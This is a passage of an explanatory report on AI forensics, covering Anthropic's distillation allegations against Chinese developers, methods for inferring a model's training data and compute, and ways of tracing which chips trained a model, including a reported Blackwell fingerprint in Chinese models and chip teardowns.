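Even the sender of a request can be uncertain, because resellers mix traffic from different customers. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that combined suspected distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of any one company's activity. Request data that can be traced to named employees is stronger evidence, although an employee may also use Claude for ordinary programming. The volume,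 coordinated timing and repeated prompts make ordinary programming an unlikely explanation for the campaigns as a whole. Anthropic describes its evidence but hasn't published the records, so outsiders have to rely on its description.

It is harder to establish whether a company trained on the answers, because the provider can't see the training. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, points out that it's hard to tell from API traffic what the buyer intends to do with the replies. A company might want them to compare Claude with its own model, or to serve customers. Anthropic nevertheless states that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It describes prompts that made Claude write out its reasoning, and software that turned the replies into training examples. Both suggest an intention to train, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows that the examples went into those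 three models.

According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs could contain the training instructions, and Anthropic may have seen more than it published.

A provider could also test the suspect model itself. It could take answers it sent to the suspicious accounts, have the same version of Claude answer the same questions again, and compare the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to the two sets. Both sets would share Claude's style and subject matter, so if the suspect consistently assigned higher probability to the original answers, that would be hard to explain unless it had trained on them. The test requires the suspect's token probabilities. The effect on any single answer may be tiny, but the provider has millions of answers to test. Anthropic reports no such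 test in either disclosure.

The accused companies have said little to help settle the matter. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published its report on the letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance and called distillation a common way to compress models.

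China's government gave a similar answer. In a statement about Kimi K3, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is common in both countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that on 9 September the ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique.

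The fact that distillation is common doesn't show whether a particular company used Claude's answers. The word also has more than one meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that it originally meant training a student to match a teacher's full set of probabilities, but now mostly means training on a stronger model's text. A company may legitimately use distillation to compress its own model and still break another company's terms by collecting answers from that company's model through false accounts. Fortune (2026) reported on this dispute over where standard practice ends. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, since it competes with the accused companies and used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

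How much the answers contributed is the least certain part. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, even though 151 million, if Alibaba kept them all, would be about fifty times the 2.9 million conversations AMD used to fine-tune Instella. The value of the answers also depends on the teacher model. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS raised a small Qwen model's score on a maths test from 32.6% to 40.6%, while answers from Llama to the same questions raised it only to 34.0%. Latent Space also notes that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher.

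Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The finding makes it plausible that distillation contributed substantially to Qwen models, but doesn't measure how much any of them gained. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, calling distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy. EconoTimes points out in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) that Anthropic's figures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

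Some commentators doubt that developers depend heavily on distillation. The newsletter Interconnected argues that not every Chinese developer needs it and that losing access would be a temporary setback, mostly for the smaller independent companies. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude at all. An improvement that looks copied from Claude could therefore have come from an open model or from the developer's own work. The developer could check by retraining the model without Claude's answers and comparing the results, but an outside analyst has neither the data nor the computers to do so.

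## Estimate the training data and the amount of computing used

Answers copied from another model are usually a small part of a model's training text. Most of the text is used in base training, and few developers disclose what that text contains or how much computing they used. An analyst can recover some of the data mixture from the tokenizer, the outputs and the weights. If the developer has published the model's size and the number of training tokens, the analyst can also estimate the amount of computing with simple arithmetic.

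### The merge list

A tokenizer is weak evidence of who made a model but good evidence of the text used to build the tokenizer. Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token and counts again. It repeats this tens of thousands of times and saves the merges in order as a merge list.

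Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to calculate the proportions of different kinds of text. Each entry in the list must have been the most frequent pair at that step. Suppose a tokenizer's sample was a share α of English and the rest Python. In every 10,000 bytes, "th" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in Python, while a double space occurs 2 times in English and 40 times in Python. If "th" comes first in the list, then

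> 30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 2α + 40(1 − α)

so α is at least 0.56. Every other entry adds more inequalities of this kind, and a solver finds the proportions that come closest to satisfying them all.

The team tested the method on tokenizers built from known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. With five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary, it was about 1.3 points. The method needs sample text similar to the tokenizer's training text. When the team used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers built from web pages in ten languages, the error rose to about 1.7 points.

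Hayase and colleagues estimated that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's was not in English. These figures describe the tokenizer's training sample, which may differ from the model's training data. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of Llama's training data, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 23% from the merge list and suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. An analyst should first check whether the merges were copied from another developer. Llama 3's first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's, and AMD's Instella uses DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer, so its merge list would reflect text that DeepSeek chose. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows that a model can run without its merge list, so a developer can also withhold the list.

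*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced tests for whether a particular dataset was in the tokenizer's sample, and found that larger datasets are easier to detect. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain that a common word gets its own token whatever the sample, but a rare string gets one only if some source repeats it often enough. If a website uses many rare strings that have their own tokens, the website was probably in the sample. To estimate how many of those strings would get tokens even without the website, the analyst builds 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers from similar text, leaving the website out of some of them.

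On a benchmark of 4,133 websites, half of which were in the sample, the AUC rose from 0.75 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.875 for one of 200,000. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 24% to 37% of the websites used. If an analyst applied the version that detected 37% to 1,000 websites, of which the developer had used 50, it would flag about 18 of those 50 and 9 or 10 of the others, so about a third of the flagged websites would be false positives.

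### Estimating the mixture from outputs and weights

If the tokenizer is borrowed, the analyst can examine the model's outputs. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) give a model neutral prompts, sort its outputs into domains with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of real code as code, but also 20% of real web text. If it labels 41% of a model's output as code, the true share of code, π, satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41, so π is 30%.

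The team scored its estimates by their overlap with the published mixture. An overlap of 95% means that 5% of the mixture is in the wrong domain. For older open models such as Llama 1, the overlap was 79% to 95% with six broad domains and 62% to 66% with seventeen. With 87 programming languages it was only 30%. Luo and colleagues took the list of domains from the developers' own documents, which an analyst investigating a secretive developer wouldn't have. The method also assumes that a model's output in a domain such as code resembles its training data in that domain, and chat training can disturb this. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method that also uses formulas for how the mixture affects a model's loss in each domain.

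With both Willow's and Plover's weights, an analyst could instead estimate the mix of data used for fine-tuning. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) creates a series of intermediate models by averaging the two sets of weights in different proportions. For each intermediate model, it calculates how training on a sample text would change the weights. If texts from one domain consistently push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, that domain probably made up a large share of the fine-tuning data.

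The estimated share of each domain was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. Both models are small and old, the domains were categories within one dataset, such as news topics, and each fine-tuning set had only 5,000 examples, so these results don't show that the method works on a modern chat model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) also starts from the weights before and after fine-tuning, but looks for text that would have trained the model equally well, which may be quite different from the text the developer used.

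### Odd tokens and memorized passages

An analyst can also ask a model about rare strings in its vocabulary to find out which ones appeared in its training data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-OSS this way. The two models share a tokenizer, and the published GPT-OSS weights include the embeddings for its tokens. The analysis picked about 50 Chinese tokens with unusually large embeddings, many of them phrases from gambling and adult websites, and asked each model four times to translate each token and name its language.

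GPT-5 answered correctly all four times for 18 of the tokens and never for 19 others. A model receives a token as a single number, without the characters inside it, so it would be unlikely to translate a token that wasn't in its training data. Correct answers are therefore good evidence that the string was in the training data, while wrong answers are weaker evidence that it was absent, because it may have appeared too few times for the model to learn it.

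The source of the strings is less certain. Correct answers tended to be more common for tokens with more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (rank correlation 0.45). GitHub hosts lists of phrases for moderators to block, so OpenAI could have picked up the phrases without collecting any adult websites. One reader objected that the size of an embedding depends on many factors. This weakens conclusions drawn from size alone, but it affects the translation test much less, because that test used size only to choose the tokens.

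If a model completes a long, distinctive and rarely quoted passage word for word, its training data almost certainly included a copy. That copy may have come from a quotation or a pirate site, so the passage doesn't identify the dataset. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) scores memorization by measuring how many short word sequences a model's completions share with the original. This method works through an API, but a low score is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the text, since models reproduce only a small part of their training data.

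### Why membership tests often fail

A membership test estimates whether a given text was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. Better versions subtract the loss of a reference model, as the distillation test does.

Even so, the signal is faint. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Developers use enormous datasets and often train on each text only once, so a single text has little effect. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts inside it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tried a test that takes much more computing because it requires training many reference models. It worked on models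 of up to a billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Many of the better published results come from flawed test sets. A common design treats Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as members of its training data and later articles as non-members. A program could separate the two groups by looking for recent dates, without using the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) did roughly this and concluded that existing evaluations couldn't be trusted. The review *SoK* (2024) found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets it examined.

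The remedy is to decide at random which texts the developer could have seen. One method *SoK* recommends is planting unique random sequences. Before anyone scrapes its website, a publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, put one on the site and keep the other 999 secret. If a model later gives the published string a higher probability than all the others, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Without such preparation, an analyst needs unpublished text of the same type, age and style for comparison, and should test a whole collection, because weak evidence from many texts can add up to strong evidence.

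### TranScope: reading the processor

*TRANSCOPE* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test in which the analyst runs the model on a disputed text and reads the processor's counters, which record activity such as memory lookups. The test does not use the model's answers.

For language models, the signal comes from how the tokenizer numbers its tokens. Common strings tend to get low numbers, and a token's number determines where its embedding sits in memory. Text unlike the sample used to build the tokenizer uses more scattered embeddings, so the processor has to look up more memory addresses. In one test, it made about 20 extra lookups in a run of 52 million cycles, too few to affect the running time but enough to show up on the counters.

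The reported accuracy is 98%, with 1.5% false positives and 2.5% false negatives. But most of the tests on language models compared film reviews with random tokens, which are easy to tell apart. Another test compared research abstracts with company emails, but the team had built the tokenizer from the text it counted as training data. A test that compared New York Times articles from 2019 with later ones has the same date problem as the Wikipedia sets. The paper also gives two figures, 56% and about 90%, for the drop in one type of memory read for the 2019 text.

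Kalyanapu and colleagues treat text that resembles the training data as if it had been in the training data. A newspaper article that the developer never collected could pass as training data if the developer had collected similar ones. If the tokenizer was borrowed, the signal might reflect the original developer's sample. An analyst who has the tokenizer can measure how scattered a text's token numbers are without hardware counters, so the counters should be most useful for locked programs that hide the tokenizer. Intel reproduced the measurements, but the largest language model tested had 2.8 billion parameters. The paper offers the result only as corroborating evidence.

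### Computing from parameters and tokens

The usual estimate of the computing used for base training is

> C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters active for each token.

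DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its developer published all the inputs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

> C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The report gives 2.664 million H800 hours for this stage, or 9.59 billion seconds, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second.

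*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), provides figures for checking this. It reports a measured 385 trillion operations per second, or 38.9% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. The peak is therefore about 989 trillion, and 340 trillion is a plausible 35% or so of it. The 340 trillion figure is lower than the measured one because the 6N formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers. The paper counts 250 billion operations per token, while 6N gives 222 billion.

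| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed from 6ND | 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds | 343 trillion per second |
| Speed from DeepSeek's count per token | 250 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds | 386 trillion per second |
| Chip hours from daily output | 14.8 trillion ÷ 272.8 billion tokens a day × 24 hours × 2,048 chips | 2.67 million hours |

The figures agree closely, but they all come from DeepSeek. The stated total is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours that the report gives per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated it from that rate instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the total would leave out time lost to failures and restarts.

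### What the check can refute

The check can expose claims that can't all be true. Training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 920,000 H800 hours even if the chips always ran at their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak speed is about twice as high, so the minimum is roughly 460,000 hours. If a developer claimed 300,000 hours for the same model and data, at least one of its figures would have to be false, though the check wouldn't show which.

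Passing the check is much weaker evidence. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours as it reported, the speed per chip would be the same. Anyone who knows the formula can invent figures that fit. The check also can't identify the chip, because the H100 has nearly the same peak speed as the H800.

The result also covers only one training run. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip hours, including later training, by an assumed rent of $2 per chip hour. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and experiments, so the figure can't show how many chips it owned or what it spent on developing the model.

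### Where the estimate breaks down

The first problem is a hidden token count. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation gives the amount of training data only as "trillions of tokens", which could mean two trillion or twenty trillion, a tenfold difference in the compute estimate. For a closed model, the number of active parameters is usually secret too. If an analyst knows the parameter count (N) and the token count (D) each to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 in either direction, so the highest plausible estimate is about 22 times the lowest. If both errors go the same way, the estimate can be off by a factor of nine.

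Published weights may also help estimate the token count. Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, so the embedding of a token that never occurs in the data gets steadily smaller. If each step multiplies it by 0.99999 and it ends at 30% of its starting size, training took about 120,000 steps. Multiplying by the number of tokens per step gives D. The GPT-OSS analysis suggests this approach, but the analyst has to know or guess the starting size, the rate of shrinkage and the tokens per step. A reader also pointed out that it fails if the model uses the same weights for reading and writing tokens.

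A derived model can cause a different error, which is to confuse the computing used for its own training with that used for its parent's. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, prunes it to 3 billion parameters and trains the result on another trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.8 × 10²² operations for the small model's own training and 7.2 × 10²³ for its parent's, which is forty times as many. The analyst should establish the lineage first and say whether the estimate includes the parent's training.

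Reinforcement learning adds computing that the count of base-training tokens doesn't include. The model writes many attempts at each task, which takes about 2N operations per token, and training on them takes another 6N. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on five trillion tokens of these attempts, the extra 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations would have raised the total by 45%. Chip time could rise even more because, according to Zhao and colleagues, memory speed often limits chips when a model generates text. DeepSeek reported only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, less than 0.2% of the total. But about three quarters of the computing for Cursor's Composer 2 came after the Kimi base model, so a typical percentage from other models wouldn't help much in estimating this share.

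Bought or distilled data is even harder to account for. The formula counts the compute used to train Plover on Cedar's answers, but not the compute used to train Cedar. Similarly, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 to reason using outputs from its R1 series, but the stated GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3 don't include R1's training. A low compute estimate for a student model can therefore be correct even if its abilities depended on a teacher that took far more compute to train.

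## Trace the training hardware

To find out which chips trained a model, an analyst can look for traces of the hardware in the model, take a chip apart, or follow the records of who bought and used which chips. These approaches answer different questions, and connecting a type of chip to a particular model usually takes several of them. The amount of computing a training run took doesn't identify the chips, because a few fast chips can do the same work as many slow ones.

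### Why two chips disagree about a sum

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round as they go, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with rounding to whole numbers. Adding 0.4 to 100.4 gives 101 after rounding, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. But if the computer adds 0.4 and 0.5 first, it rounds 0.9 to 1, and 100.4 plus 1 rounds to 101.

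Different types of GPU, the chip that does most AI computing, have different numbers of cores, so software cuts a large multiplication into different pieces for each type. As a result, they add numbers in different orders. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that memory delays, which also differ between types, can change the order further. The results differ only slightly. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) added ten thousand products of 0.0001 each on two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact total is 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave 0.99999905.

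These differences are mostly consistent. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* tested dozens of setups, and nearly all of them produced bit-for-bit identical results when rerun. An analyst can therefore treat the differences as a fingerprint of the setup.

In *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) ran three image-recognition models on nine machines with ordinary processors, three of their own and six rented in the cloud. They then grouped the machines that gave identical outputs. The simplest model produced four groups, and each of the other two produced six. Two neighbouring generations of Intel processor gave identical results every time, so this method could not tell them apart.

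Part of the fingerprint came from software. Before a model runs, a program can prepare a calculation plan to suit the machine. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one plan on all three of their own computers, the results were identical. Plans prepared on different computers gave different results even when run on the same computer. So a software update could change the fingerprint even if the chip stayed the same.

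### Identifying the chip that runs a model

The same approach works on language models, with limits. When Zhang and colleagues knew the model and could see its numerical scores, they identified the GPU with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. When they didn't know the model, their accuracy was at best three times that of guessing. In their tests on image models, they could not tell apart two GPUs with very similar specifications.

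Wimbauer and colleagues needed only the text of a model's replies. They chose prompts where a tiny numerical difference can change the answer, such as a yes-or-no question on whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. A small Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of 38% on a system with an A100 and 56% on one with an H100, although the two systems also ran different software. The team recorded replies from 30 combinations of software and GPU, covering three GPU types, and trained a classifier to recognise each combination.

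When the service always picked the most likely token, 113 prompts were enough for the classifier to identify the GPU every time. When the service sampled its replies at random, as chat services often do, accuracy with 50 replies per prompt fell to between 58% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing. The perfect score also applies only to systems the classifier had already seen, so an analyst has to know the model and its hidden instructions, and build a working copy of every system that might be running it. The team considers this infeasible for the services of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

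Even a correct match may cover several products. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists the same fingerprint for NVIDIA's A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti under one version of the software, and a different shared fingerprint for all three under a later version. This contradicts *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), which describes these deviations as unique to a GPU model, though not to an individual GPU.

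The main limitation of all these tests for tracing a model's origin is that they identify the machine that runs the model, which may have had no part in training it. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) cites reports that DeepSeek serves its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. A perfect test of that service would find Ascend chips even if DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on NVIDIA chips.

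Srivastava and colleagues found that training on different GPU types produced different weights, even with the same random seed and software version. But an outsider can't use this difference to identify the chip, because the comparison requires repeating the training with the developer's data, code and settings.

A cooperative developer could provide evidence of how a model was trained. Srivastava and colleagues propose that the developer log how certain numbers were rounded, so that an auditor with another type of GPU can reproduce the training exactly. They tested this on models of 23 million and 117 million parameters, which are very small by current standards. The scheme checks whether the developer followed the stated procedure, but it can't identify the chip because it deliberately cancels out the differences between chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models'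 Training Data* also relies on the developer's cooperation to show which data and how much computing produced a model.

*Hawkeye* (2026) may be more useful for identifying the chip. It exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, but the user has to specify the GPU. If an auditor had the data for one training step and the developer's saved weights from before and after it, they could in principle repeat the multiplications as each candidate GPU would do them and see which version matches the later weights. Most developers don't release these records.

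### The starting values as a trace of the hardware

Finished weights usually don't record which chips computed them, but in November 2026 the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs found a way to learn something about the hardware from published weights alone. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, looks for traces of the random values the weights had before training.

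A computer generates these random numbers from a seed, a single number that determines the whole sequence. On a GPU, many threads generate numbers in parallel, each from its own sequence, and the number of threads depends on how many cores the chip has. Suppose a toy chip has three threads, A, B and C. It fills the first six weights with

> A₁ B₁ C₁ A₂ B₂ C₂

A chip with four threads and the same seed fills them with

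> A₁ B₁ C₁ D₁ A₂ B₂

From the fourth weight onwards, the two models start with different values. Training then changes the weights but doesn't completely erase their starting values. The analyst tries many seeds and thread counts, regenerates the starting values for each combination, and checks whether they correlate with the finished weights. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding depends on the thread count this search recovers.

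With so many weights, even a very weak correlation can be convincing. For 100 million weights, chance correlations are typically about 0.0001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be 100 standard deviations from zero.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, and expected the best chance match to reach about 8 standard deviations. This is slightly cautious, since the normal distribution gives a figure closer to 7.3. Six models matched Blackwell, NVIDIA's latest generation in the study, and the strongest evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, which is too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

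Blackwell chips require an American licence for export to China, and no such licence has been reported. Two of the six models are Moonshot AI's, including Kimi K3. These are the readings for the other three companies:

| Developer | Model | Released | Chip that generated the starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | Blackwell B200 or B300 |
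| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | Blackwell B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 |

The method can't separate a B200 from a B300 because both have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. In the previous generation, Hopper, the H100 SXM, H200 and H800 also share a fingerprint. LexisNexis reports that NVIDIA designed the H800 for China and sold it there until the United States restricted it in 2023, so a Hopper reading alone doesn't suggest that anyone broke export rules.

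Unemployment Labs checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the developer every time. With only 24 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 12%. For NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, the technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and the method found 152 cores. DePue also reproduced the DeepSeek-V4-Flash match on a physical Blackwell chip.

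The only other explanation he found is specially configured AMD hardware, which the United States also restricts. He ruled it out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Other teams can repeat the search because all the weights are public.

A developer could generate the starting values on one machine and train on others, because generating them takes far less time than training. Normally, though, the training program generates them as its first step, on the same machines. The fingerprint is therefore strong evidence that a developer had access to Blackwell chips and moderate evidence that it trained on them. The developer could also have done part of the training on other chips. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, which would be compatible with the fingerprint.

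A derived model could also inherit its parent model's trace. Cursor trained Composer 2 on B300 chips, but started from Kimi K2.5, which the test classifies as trained on Hopper chips. If Composer 2's weights were public, the test would probably give the same result for it.

### What the number format suggests

Developers publish weights in various number formats, and chips differ in which formats their circuits support. The H100 can calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), while the older A100 can't. Blackwell added circuits for a 4-bit format, FP4. FP4 weights may therefore suggest that a model was trained on Blackwell chips, but they don't prove it.

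But almost any chip can convert weights from one format to another. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek introduced FP4 during post-training, after the main training run. The training program kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, rounded the expert weights to FP4 so the model would learn to cope with low precision, and converted them back to FP8 for the calculations. Because the calculations used FP8, they didn't need FP4 circuits, and DeepSeek could have produced the same file format on Hopper chips.

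The format doesn't even determine which chips can run the model. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) ran the published FP4 weights on AMD's MI250 accelerators, which have no FP4 circuits. The software unpacked the numbers during the calculation, which slowed it down.

A number format can support a hypothesis about the training hardware if the developer's report also describes the arithmetic used in base training. For example, a report of FP8 training makes the A100 unlikely. The format of the released file alone is very weak evidence, because developers often choose it to save memory for users.

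### How to take a chip apart

None of these traces shows who manufactured a chip or whether its label is accurate. To find out, an analyst needs the chip itself. A laboratory usually does a teardown in five steps:

1. Read the markings on the package, the protective casing. They often give a part number and a date code, but the date is usually when someone packaged the chip, not when a factory made the silicon.
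2. Remove the package with acid, heat or polishing, and look for markings on the die, the piece of silicon inside. Designers often print a code name and a year there. The year usually refers to the design.
3. Photograph the die under a microscope, layer by layer, and compare its layout with dies of known origin. Two dies with the same layout almost certainly come from the same design.
4. Cut through the die and measure the cross-section with an electron microscope. The useful dimensions include the spacing of the transistors' gates and fins and of the lowest metal wires. Each manufacturer's process has its own combination of dimensions, materials and shapes, so these identify the factory's process.
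5. Identify the memory chips and other components, which often come from other companies.

In September 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, with a 7-nanometre process. This settled whether SMIC could make such a chip at all, which was important for export controls. But a teardown of one phone, or even several, can't show how many of SMIC's chips worked, what they cost or how many the company could produce.

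The phone also contained memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the United States introduced restrictions. The teardown showed who made the memory but not how Huawei got it. Huawei could have used old stock or bought the memory from a reseller.

The same difficulty came up with Huawei's Ascend chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It had already stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. The teardown showed who made the die, but investigators needed TSMC's order records to try to trace how it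 reached Huawei.

A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in samples of the newer Ascend 910C, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC said the die appeared to be the same kind as the one examined in 2024, not a more recent product. Huawei could have stockpiled dies and packaged them later, so the 910C's release date is weak evidence that TSMC made the dies recently or was still supplying Huawei.

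China's semiconductor association recommends that importers declare a chip's origin as the place where its wafer was fabricated. By that rule, these dies would be Taiwanese, although Huawei designed and sold the finished chip. A teardown can't show that a chip trained any model, because past jobs leave no record on the chip that a microscope could reveal.

### From a chip to a training run

To connect chips to a model, an analyst has to establish that a company obtained the chips, that they were working in a particular place, that the developer could use them, and that it used them for this training run. Different records cover different points.

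Sales and customs records show the type and number of chips, the buyer and the declared destination. They become less reliable after a resale, and smugglers have reason to falsify them. Leases and cloud contracts can show who was entitled to use the chips and when, but not what the customer ran on them. A Chinese company may rent chips in another country, so its use of a chip doesn't show that anyone shipped the chip to China.

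Satellite images can show a building, its cooling equipment and its power supply, which together give a rough upper limit on how many chips it could hold. They are less useful for the training runs discussed here. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000, if DeepSeek trained it on the chips that generated its starting values. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment, 2,500 GPUs would need 5 megawatts. A data centre of that size is hard to identify in satellite images, and a rented hall inside a larger building would be invisible.

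*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so the supply chain is narrow. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which makes each site harder to notice.

Developers' papers are the simplest source because they may name both the chip and the model. But Ríos and colleagues examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no public sign of the training hardware for more than 40%. The share without reliable evidence may be even higher, because their program counted any mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, as strong evidence of NVIDIA hardware. A code repository may mention CUDA simply because users need it to run the model.

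Insiders can directly link the chips to the training run, but they may be mistaken or have an interest in the outcome. Internal records are better evidence if someone can obtain them. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House committee on China, cited records on NVIDIA's technical help for DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the records described how DeepSeek had adapted its R1 model to H800 chips. They covered 2024, so they didn't provide evidence about the hardware used for V4.

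### DeepSeek-V4 and the Blackwell chips

The allegations about V4 show how much each kind of evidence can establish. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said that companies had installed the chips in data centres in countries where NVIDIA could sell them, waited until equipment makers had inspected the sites, then dismantled the servers and shipped the chips to China (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025).

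If that account is right, the sales records, customs declarations and even the inspection reports would have been accurate when written, but they would not have covered the hardware's last journey. NVIDIA replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it follows up every tip, as quoted in ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

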